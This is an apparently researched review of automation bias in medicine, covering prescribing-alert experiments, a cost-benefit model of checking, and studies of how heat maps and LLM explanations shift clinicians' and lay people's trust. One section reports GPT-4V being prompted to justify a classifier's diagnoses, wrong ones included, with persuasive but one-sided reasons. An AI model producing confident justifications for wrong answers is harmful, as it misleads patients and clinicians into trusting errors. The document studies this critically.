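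In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, as well as in people doing several at once. They examined 40 studies, six of them from health care, to test whether the bias occurred only during multitasking, as most human-factors researchers then believed. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high verification complexity, meaning that it was hard to establish whether the automation was right. An operator can verify a warning light by glancing at the gauge beside it, but a doctor verifying a diagnosis has to gather several findings and work out what they mean together.

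A doctor who considers one case at a time in a quiet office is therefore still at risk, but the evidence is patchy. Lyell and Coiera found that researchers reported the bias in very different ways, and that few reported a statistical comparison with people working without automation.

### What medical students looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded how clinical users check alerts. They returned to the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* to examine what the participants had read before they decided.

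The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. They prescribed for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to leave out the dangerous medicine and prescribe the rest. Every student did one short and one long list under each of three conditions:

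- With no support, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was switched off.
- With correct support, it gave an alert for the dangerous medicine.
- With incorrect support, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alarm for a safe one.

Each list with incorrect support allowed one omission error, prescribing the dangerous medicine, and one commission error, leaving out the safe one. The researchers balanced the patients across the conditions and randomised the order. They excluded three further scenarios from the original experiment because a pop-up task had interrupted the students while they read.

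The system included a standard Australian drug reference. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had confirmed that its pages contained enough information to identify the errors. A video showed the students how to use the reference, and a log recorded which medicines' pages each student opened and for how long. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

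| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 8% | 7% | 67% |
| Share of task time spent on reference pages | 34% | 18% | 27% |

The first two rows combine the short and long lists. The last row covers only scenarios in which the student opened at least one page, and a software fault and other problems removed about a fifth of those.

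Despite the instruction to double-check, students opened a page of the reference in only 64.7% of scenarios. Thirty-four students opened at least one page in every scenario, and eleven never opened any. Those who looked spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when they had support, whether it was correct or not. With correct support this did no harm, since omission errors fell to 8%. But correct and incorrect support looked much the same on the screen, with an alert for one medicine on the list, so students had to check to tell them apart.

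Incorrect support also changed which medicines the students looked up. Significantly fewer of them opened the page for the dangerous medicine than when they had no support. With correct support, about as many opened it as with none, presumably because the alert named that medicine and linked to its page. If so, alerts lead students to check the medicines named in the alert and to check the others on the list less. A student could investigate a false alarm carefully and never look up the medicine that would harm the patient.

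Students who did not open the relevant page made more errors. They raised more false alarms on both short and long lists, and they prescribed more dangerous medicines whenever the support was incorrect. Without support, the link between skipping the page and making errors was clear only for long lists. With incorrect support, students who wrongly left out the safe medicine spent 23.6% of their time on reference pages, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. The difference was smaller for the dangerous medicine, at 24.7% for students who prescribed it and 28.4% for those who avoided it.

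With incorrect support, 46% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the page that would have revealed the problem, as did 35% of students with no support. Automation therefore cannot be the whole reason. Some students probably did not understand what they read, or overlooked the relevant line in the patient's history. Lyell and colleagues cite Manzey and two colleagues' suggestion that automation leads people to put less mental effort into the evidence they check, which could explain part of the difference.

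The researchers controlled which alerts the students saw, so it is reasonable to conclude that the alerts caused the drop in checking. But the students chose whether to open a page, and those who did may have been more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway. Lyell and colleagues think the reduced checking very likely caused errors. This is plausible because the answer was on the page, but confirming it would require an experiment that assigned some students to read the page.

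The students also had little prescribing experience, no time limit and no real patient. These conditions could skew the results in either direction, because a working doctor knows more about drugs and has more to lose but has less time to look things up.

### When checking is worth the trouble

A student who skips the reference may be careless, or may have judged that looking was not worth the effort. A simple model describes that judgement. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to clinical data. Checking pays when

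p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would reveal an error if there is one. L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the burden of checking, mainly time and effort, measured in the same units as L.

| User | p | d | L | c | Expected benefit of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 2 | No |
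| Expert | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Expert after a long run of good advice | 0.01 | 0.7 | 100 | 1 | 0.7 | No |

The novice and the expert start with the same opinion of the system. The novice doesn't check because it would take them longer than the expert and they would probably miss the error. With these numbers, the novice should check only if the chance of an error is above 15%, while the expert should check if it is above about 1.4%.

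Good advice can lower p quickly. Suppose the expert starts out like someone who has seen one error in ten answers. After ninety more answers with no error noticed, the tally is one in a hundred, and checking no longer seems worthwhile. The expert will then notice few errors, because finding them usually requires a check. If the system gets worse, perhaps after an update or in a new group of patients, the expert's estimate may stay at 1%.

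If the system really is wrong only 1% of the time, the expert is right to stop checking, because the effort of checking every answer would outweigh the benefit. But this reasoning can fail when the 1% is an average of very different cases. Suppose 5% of cases are missing a decisive finding, and the system is wrong in 10% of those cases and in 0.5% of the cases with complete information. The overall error rate is then about 1%. The expected benefit of checking is 0.35 times the effort for a complete case and 7 times the effort for an incomplete one, provided that the expert knows what to look for. An expert who goes by the average will skip the checks on both.

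PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* lists commonly proposed causes of over-reliance that fit the model quite well. People prefer to use the least mental effort, which matters more when c is high. They often believe that a machine's analysis is better than a human's, which lowers p. They may also leave some of the responsibility to the machine and so feel only part of L. An explanation that points the user to the right evidence could lower c.

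Research on trust and confidence also supports the model. In experiments Goddard reviewed, people relied on automation less when they were confident in their own decisions. In another experiment, they relied on it more when they trusted it. In the model, trust lowers p, and self-confidence probably raises d because confident people expect to recognise an error. A chatbot's fluent, confident prose might lower p without making the answers better. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

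### Inattention, workload and shared responsibility

People may also stop checking without deciding to. Their attention can drift away from a system that seldom fails, which can look as if they had decided that checking wasn't worthwhile. Goddard found that complacency tends to grow when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable, which is what we would expect from either drifting attention or a deliberate decision.

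*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* makes it even harder to infer from such findings that people calculate whether checking is worthwhile. A connectionist model is a network of simple linked units that learns from experience. This one reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity, varying reliability, and occasionally handing control back to the operator. It does so without explicitly comparing benefits and drawbacks, so people could show all these patterns out of habit.

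Looking but not seeing is evidence for inattention, because someone who has opened the right page has already done part of the work of checking and has good reason to use what is there. The cost-benefit model can explain this failure only if careful reading is treated as a further effort that people may decide isn't worthwhile. Students who avoided errors spent somewhat longer on the reference, which fits that explanation and wandering attention equally well.

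Changing the stakes would be a better test of whether the cost-benefit model or habit explains why people check less. Under the cost-benefit model, checking is more worthwhile when an error would do more harm, even if errors are no more frequent, whereas a habit formed over hundreds of routine cases should carry over to a grave one. In a later simulator study of professional aircrews, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found that performance depended partly on the importance of the event. This gives the cost-benefit model some support, although important events may also be more noticeable.

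Workload may also reduce checking. Goddard describes evidence that time pressure and heavy workloads push people towards automated advice, but in one of the reviewed studies people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. In the prescribing experiment, students with long lists spent 19.5% of their time on reference pages, compared with 33.6% for short lists. Combined with the median task times, these shares give a rough estimate of 8 seconds of reading per medicine on long lists and 18 seconds on short ones.

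The students with more to do therefore checked each medicine less, but they did not make more errors when the support was incorrect. They prescribed the dangerous medicine in 75% of long lists and 79% of short ones. Interruptions made no detectable difference either. The extra medicines may not have made the task hard enough for a fair test, because students without support also missed the danger about equally often on long and short lists.

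Lyell and colleagues summarise another analysis of the same experiment, which found that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who avoided them. If overload had caused the errors, their load should have been higher. The simplest explanation is that checking takes mental effort and these students skipped it. Workload may still matter on a busy ward, but these students over-relied on the alerts without being overloaded.

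A third possibility is diffusion of responsibility, in which people make less effort because they feel that the machine shares the task. If so, making people more accountable should lead them to check more, but the results are mixed. In two of the studies that Goddard reviewed, people became more vigilant when they were held accountable. In a study of pilots, assigning accountability had no effect, but pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to take care.

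*Check the box!*, a study of automated advice in hiring, compared a group told that the system made errors, a group told that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group given neither message. On one set of more detailed pages, the group warned about errors clicked 22 times on average, compared with 14.5 in the responsibility group and 12.5 in the control group. In the cost-benefit model, the warning raises p, and the results suggest that this increased checking more than stressing responsibility did.

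The evidence is not strong, however. Each group had only about 30 people, individuals varied widely, and the warned group spent about half as long as the control group on the less detailed pages. The warning may have affected which pages people examined more than it affected how much they checked overall.

No single explanation covers all of this. Beliefs about reliability and the effort of looking seem to influence whether people check, while attention influences what they take in. A quicker check would therefore help a doctor who considers the drug reference too slow, but not one who opens it and reads without thinking.

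### Checks that would reveal a missing finding

Most of these experiments measured whether people checked that the advice was correct. Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which participants could verify the automation. In the prescribing experiment, every student could find the answer on a page a few clicks away.

In the cost-benefit model, rereading the chest-pain patient's message to make up for the missing ECG has a d of zero, so the effort is wasted however large the loss might be. Rereading may even do harm, because if the story fits "muscle strain" the second time, the reader may feel reassured and lower p without any new evidence.

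Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's method could also measure sufficiency checks if researchers counted the missing finding among those that a full check requires. A doctor who noticed that there was no ECG and ordered one would then score well. A log that records only the pages people open, like the one in the prescribing experiment, would not record that check.

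## How explanations change trust

An explanation is anything a system displays to support its answer. Developers add explanations partly to help users tell good advice from bad, but the common kinds differ in how much they let users check.

Suppose a man photographs a mole on his back, and an app identifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app could support that answer with a confidence figure, such as 87%. Researchers can test such figures by comparing them with how often the app was right over thousands of cases, but the man has only one mole, so he has to decide whether to believe the figure without being able to test it.

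A heat map colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer, so the user can check whether the classifier responded to the mole or to a stray hair beside it. In the systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 17 of the 26 papers on skin-cancer tools included image-based explanations, most commonly a heat map called GradCAM. However, colour over the mole does not show how the mole affected the classifier's answer. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* also warns that GradCAM may highlight a broad region instead of a precise structure.

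The app could instead show similar pictures from its training data for the man to compare with his mole. This is more useful if the pictures include harmless moles as well as melanomas. If the app shows only pictures with the label it has already chosen, he will see melanomas that look like his mole and won't learn that many harmless moles look like it too.

Finally, an LLM can give reasons in prose, such as a mole's irregular border and uneven colour. The user can look at the border again, but the picture doesn't show how often harmless moles have borders like that.

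### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of explanation. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 pictures as melanoma or harmless mole. A tutorial taught them the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). The researchers selected the pictures so that the classifier was right about exactly 10 of each person's 12.

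Every participant saw the classifier's prediction. Depending on the group, it came with a confidence figure alone, a heat map, three similar pictures that all had the predicted label, or a list of reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM that accepts images. Some participants judged the pictures before seeing any advice (human-first), while others saw the advice from the start (AI-first). The changes in accuracy below are based on the human-first participants, since only they made judgments without advice.

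| Explanation | Change when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Reasons from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which gives matching figures for the LLM explanations (a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%).

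Across all four groups, the advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles that people had mistaken for cancer, while accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

The differences between explanations are less certain than they appear in the table. Compared with the bare prediction, neither the extra gain from right LLM advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant on its own. However, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was significantly larger when GPT-4V supplied reasons (34.5 points) than when people saw only a prediction and a confidence figure (23.2 points, p = 0.032).

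If the gains and losses were the same in a real app, a rough calculation suggests that GPT-4V's reasons would produce higher average accuracy than a bare prediction when the classifier was right in more than about 58% of cases. If it was right only half the time, perhaps because people sent blurred photographs, the reasons would lower users' accuracy by 3.9 points and the bare prediction would lower it by 3.0. People might learn to distrust an app that was wrong so often, which would reduce both losses. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

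### Good explanations and convincing ones

Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate how accurate each explanation was and how much it would help with a diagnosis. The explanations were heat maps, sets of similar pictures and lists of reasons. The dermatologists agreed only moderately. The researchers could then compare the expert ratings with what lay people did, which tests persuasiveness better than asking people whether they liked an explanation.

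Lay people often followed written explanations that the experts had rated poorly. When the classifier was correct but the explanation was poor, GPT-4V's written explanations improved accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar pictures. With highly rated explanations, correct advice had much the same effect in all three formats. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay users found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

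Explanations that experts rated highly could also mislead lay users. When the classifier was wrong and the experts had rated the explanation highly, lay users lost about 12 points more with GPT-4V's reasons than with heat maps. An explanation can describe a picture accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly present. A careful user could check each reason, find some truth in all of them, and become more convinced of a wrong answer.

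AI advice raised lay people's confidence by only about 1.5 points on average. But when the prediction was wrong, people who had read GPT-4V's reasons were worse calibrated than the other groups.

The method used to generate these explanations probably made them more misleading. The classifier made each diagnosis, and the researchers then sent GPT-4V the picture with the classifier's label, whether right or wrong, and asked for short bullet points justifying it. The prompt also told GPT-4V not to refuse or add anything else, so it had to justify even the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Their results show how lay people respond to a one-sided case from an early 2024 model, and a newer LLM that was free to disagree with the classifier might mislead them less.

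### Physicians and students

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to look at 12 pictures of skin disease and type up to three possible diagnoses for each, with no multiple-choice options. Most of the pictures showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The researchers again used selection to control the classifier's accuracy, this time aiming for about 79%. Without selection it would have done far worse, since its balanced accuracy (the average across conditions) on the four main conditions was only 48%.

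Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. Advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions without explanations helped most (25.8 points) and those with GPT-4V's reasons helped least (17.7), although the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice changed accuracy by at most about two points with any explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

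The experiment provides only weak evidence for this, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Wrong advice can lower people's scores only on cases they would otherwise have got right. If the physicians had copied every wrong prediction, their accuracy on those cases would have fallen by about 11.5 points, assuming the cases were no harder than the rest. The lay group had about 70 points to lose. The two groups also did different tasks, so the contrast could come from the task as much as from medical training.

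The scoring may also have hidden some reliance on the classifier. The share of cases in which any of the physician's three diagnoses was right rose by 43.5 percentage points, twice the rise for the first diagnosis. Many physicians must therefore have entered the classifier's suggestion second or third. If they did the same with wrong suggestions, their first diagnosis would not have changed, but in practice a patient might have been tested or treated for the wrong disease.

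GPT-4V's reasons made the physicians better calibrated. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the reasons and 0.08 without any AI. When the advice was wrong, their confidence also tracked their accuracy better than it did for physicians who saw the other explanations. Xu and colleagues suggest that reading the reasons may have made physicians think harder about the picture, but it did not lead them to more correct answers.

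To compare levels of training on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students. They counted participants as "deferential" if they were wrong every time the classifier was. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease. The comparison between students and physicians is better evidence that training matters than the comparison with lay people, because students and physicians saw the same kind of cases.

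But this definition of deference has a serious weakness, because a person can meet it without following any advice. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions on average. A physician who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both cases wrong if there were two, and a 69% chance of getting all three wrong if there were three. Most physicians who ignored the advice would therefore count as deferential. The problem is smaller for lay people, who each saw exactly two wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the advice and was right 70% of the time would have only a 9% chance of getting both wrong.

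The same weakness affects the study's other conclusion that people who need the most help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Less skilled people would meet the definition of deferential more often because they guess wrong more often on their own, though they may well also rely more on advice. Measuring how often people switched their answers to match wrong advice would avoid most of this problem.

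### Seeing the advice first

In the AI-first groups, the researchers hid the advice after participants answered and let them reconsider. This gave them as many chances to answer as the human-first groups had.

Final accuracy was about the same for both lay people and physicians whether or not the advice came first, but more participants were deferential when it did. The average increase for lay people was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw GPT-4V's reasons. Columbia DBMI's account of the published version also reports that physicians were particularly deferential when LLM explanations were shown first.

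The 19-point rise should be treated with caution because it amounts to only three or four people, and the flawed definition of deference applies to all of them. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each. The result fits the idea that people anchor on the first answer they see, but it needs testing in a larger experiment. Until then, the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice should be taken to apply mainly to those who had already committed to an answer.

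### Different formats for clinicians

Other studies have tested clinicians who already knew more about the task. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with a heat map of the chest X-ray. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. The biased models' heat maps marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which was a clue that something was wrong, but most of the clinicians evidently did not use it.

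Dermatologists have done somewhat better with explanations designed to resemble their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. But individual results varied, with 34 improving and 20 getting worse. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, though greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

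Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), compared three ways of presenting an LLM's answer. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience and gave each of them 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

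- a short answer with a single diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions from most to least likely and gave a brief reason for each
- a step-by-step explanation that led to a single diagnosis

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful eye that had been blind for several years, a mass in that eye socket, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The step-by-step explanation linked these findings and gave the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but the differential diagnosis listed a different kind of cancer first.

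The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The table gives ranges where the results depended on whether the explanation itself was correct. "Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

| Format | GPT-4's first choice was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
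| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format significantly improved on working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helped because radiologists could inspect the reasoning and catch GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the differential diagnosis supports this, but radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with the short answer and with the step-by-step explanation. The explanation seems to have made them more willing to accept right answers without making them better at rejecting wrong ones.

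Part of the improvement also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate. Radiologists were still more accurate with the step-by-step format in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the researchers found no significant advantage among cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the analysis this way removes many of the cases in which the advice mattered most.

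The high rate of following wrong differential diagnoses is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and radiologists might have made some of them without its help. Even so, the results show that more explanation is not always better, since the differential diagnosis was the longest format, at about 209 words on average, and the least helpful.

These radiologists benefited most from the fullest reasoning, while the primary care physicians in the skin experiment benefited least from GPT-4V's reasons. Expertise may explain the difference, because a radiologist can judge whether findings support a diagnosis. But GPT-4V also wrote its reasons to justify another system's answer, whereas GPT-4 wrote its step-by-step explanation as part of producing its own. Even then, the stated steps may not have determined the answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

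### Checking or persuasion

Researchers disagree about whether explanations mainly help people check advice or persuade them to accept it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments, 11 of them in health care, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

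Several of the medical experiments in the review fit this conclusion. In a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists seem to have concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation made participants significantly better at spotting wrong advice. When 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with an AI's help, the simplest explanations were the most misleading. Longer explanations do not reliably solve the problem, because other experiments in the review found that complex ones overload people.

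Romeo and Conti's review excluded conference papers, a major outlet for research on how people use computers, and did not pool the results into an average effect. The most common measure of automation bias was agreement with wrong advice. On its own, that measure can't distinguish an explanation that persuades people from one that helps them make better use of right advice but leads to a few more errors.

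Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. In the cost-benefit model, an explanation is useful if it makes checking easier, which matters most when the task is hard. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed a stricter condition, that explanations improve joint decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Explanations for a maze can meet this condition well because anyone can trace the proposed route to the exit, but explanations for a diagnosis seldom can. The man with the mole can confirm that its border is irregular, but he needs outside knowledge to conclude from this that it is melanoma.

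If explanations help people check advice, people should follow right advice at least as often as before and wrong advice less often. If explanations persuade people, they should follow both more often. The lay people who read GPT-4V's reasons fit the persuasion pattern. The radiologists fall in between, since step-by-step reasoning led them to accept more right answers than the short answer did, without reducing their acceptance of wrong ones. The heat maps in the *JAMA* trial slightly reduced the harm from biased predictions, which would fit the checking pattern, but the reduction was too small to rule out chance.

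This evidence does not refute Fok and Weld, because few of these explanations let the user verify a diagnosis. But their position becomes hard to test if researchers decide only afterwards which explanations allowed verification. In a fairer test, independent experts would rate how well each explanation lets users verify a diagnosis before anyone uses it, and researchers would then check whether the highest-rated explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice. The dermatologists' ratings in the skin experiment can't be used for this, because they measured accuracy and usefulness.

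Giving people the underlying evidence is another way to make checking easier. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to evaluate an AI system that judged whether factual claims were true. Participants could open two source documents in the same window, and consistently found them the most useful information available, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the system also gave a prose explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

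The task was not medical, and few users of clinical chatbots will find the evidence so easy to reach. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. If clinicians behave similarly, they may be less likely to read the research when given a fluent summary with references than when given only a list of references.

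### What an explanation leaves out

If the chatbot explained to the woman with chest pain why it suggested muscle strain, it would probably list the facts she had typed. That would make it easier for her to check whether the suggestion was correct, but would not help her check whether the chatbot had enough information.

A heat map has the same limitation, because it can only mark what is in the picture. A confidence figure might fall when information is missing, but it would not show why. A score of 60% could mean that the findings conflict or that the most important one is absent, so the user would not know whether to look for more information. Similar cases could be more helpful if they came with a full record. If the chatbot showed the woman a case like her neighbour's, with a normal ECG and two negative troponin tests, she might notice that she had had neither an ECG nor a troponin test.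 The similar pictures in the skin experiment had no such record.

Prose is the only one of the four in which a model could easily name the missing finding, but developers have to ask for it. GPT-4V's instructions for lay readers were instead to follow the ABCDE rule but skip any criterion without visual evidence. The E criterion is change over time, which a single photograph cannot show, so the list of reasons would tend to omit it without comment, even though the man with the mole may know that the mole has doubled in size since spring.

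Listing several diagnoses may not help either. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that clinicians can feel a list of five covers every possibility and stop considering others. They cite older research which found that people tend to overlook branches omitted from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Radiologists who saw the list may have overlooked missing diagnoses in the same way, although the experiment did not test this directly. A list of findings that support a diagnosis could plausibly lead clinicians to overlook missing tests too.

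The two main experiments can't settle the question because neither varied how much information the user had. Everyone in the skin experiment worked from a picture alone, without the patient's age, medical history or an examination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from normal practice. The radiologists worked from published teaching cases, which were written to be solvable.

The fact-checking experiment comes closer to measuring whether users check that the information is sufficient. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. One group also saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, which showed where the source documents agreed or conflicted. Such explanations can reveal conflicts in the available evidence, but not that a document is missing because nobody retrieved it.

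A clinical version could mix complete and incomplete cases and vary the explanation. Some explanations would list any important missing information or note that there was none, while others would give only the reasons for the diagnosis. If listing missing information helped, doctors would request more findings only in the incomplete cases.

Xu and colleagues may already have relevant data, because their physicians also recorded whether they would refer the patient in each picture to a dermatologist or order a biopsy. Comparing those answers across the four kinds of explanation could show whether convincing reasons make a physician less likely to order the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis.

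## Physicians, residents and medical students

Clinical training could protect doctors from bad advice by improving the answer they would reach on their own or by making them better at recognising that the advice is wrong. Either effect would lead senior doctors to answer correctly more often than junior ones when a system fails, so telling the two effects apart requires knowing how both groups would have done without the system.

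### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but were simulated by the researchers. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suspicious). The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns below show the results Sánchez reports, and the last is calculated from them for all 40 mammograms.

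| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | All 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The three groups hardly differed when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they misclassified most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

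Without unaided ratings of the same 12 mammograms as a baseline, these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the harm of a wrong suggestion and how much from losing the help of a correct one.

The error rate also limits how far the results apply to ordinary practice. If a system were wrong in 5% of cases and radiologists behaved as they did here, the least experienced would score about 77% overall and the most experienced about 80%, and a hospital that tracked only average accuracy might never notice the difference. But complacency tends to grow when a system seldom fails, so radiologists might miss a larger share of its errors. And because the researchers chose which mammograms got a wrong suggestion, the errors may not resemble those of a real system, which could occur mostly on images that people also find difficult. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments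 as hypotheses for further testing.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers rate 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, both with and without AI marks. Some marks wrongly labeled normal vessels as aneurysms. Without AI, each experience group rated 60% to 63% of the scans that had false marks in the AI version as unremarkable. With the false marks, the share dropped to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and 46.7% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Since the groups were about equal without AI, differences in unaided accuracy can't explain why the false marks affected them differently. But each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, and a rating one step above unremarkable was not necessarily a diagnosis of an aneurysm.

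An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but gets no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer. Skill in interpreting lesions is of little use if the expert never looks at the lesion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked less often and for less time in those cases.

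### Eardrums, from students to senior doctors

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of experience. The researchers showed 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked them to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. Participants first did this alone, then saw the same photographs in a new order with invented probability scores that the researchers presented as AI support. The correct diagnosis had the highest score for 18 photographs, and a wrong one did for the other three.

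The researchers calculated an automation-bias ratio from the cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI then disagreed. Their counts fit this formula:

automation-bias ratio = right answers abandoned ÷ right answers kept

Participants abandoned 174 right answers and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean they abandoned half. In the table, the accuracy columns cover the three photographs with wrong advice, and the last two columns show the study's ratios as percentages.

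| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with wrong advice | Automation-bias ratio | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 58% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 47% | 60% |

Hedman and colleagues, who interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, are too generous in concluding that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. These physicians still abandoned almost half of their right answers, and their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than in any other group. They remained the most accurate group mainly because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

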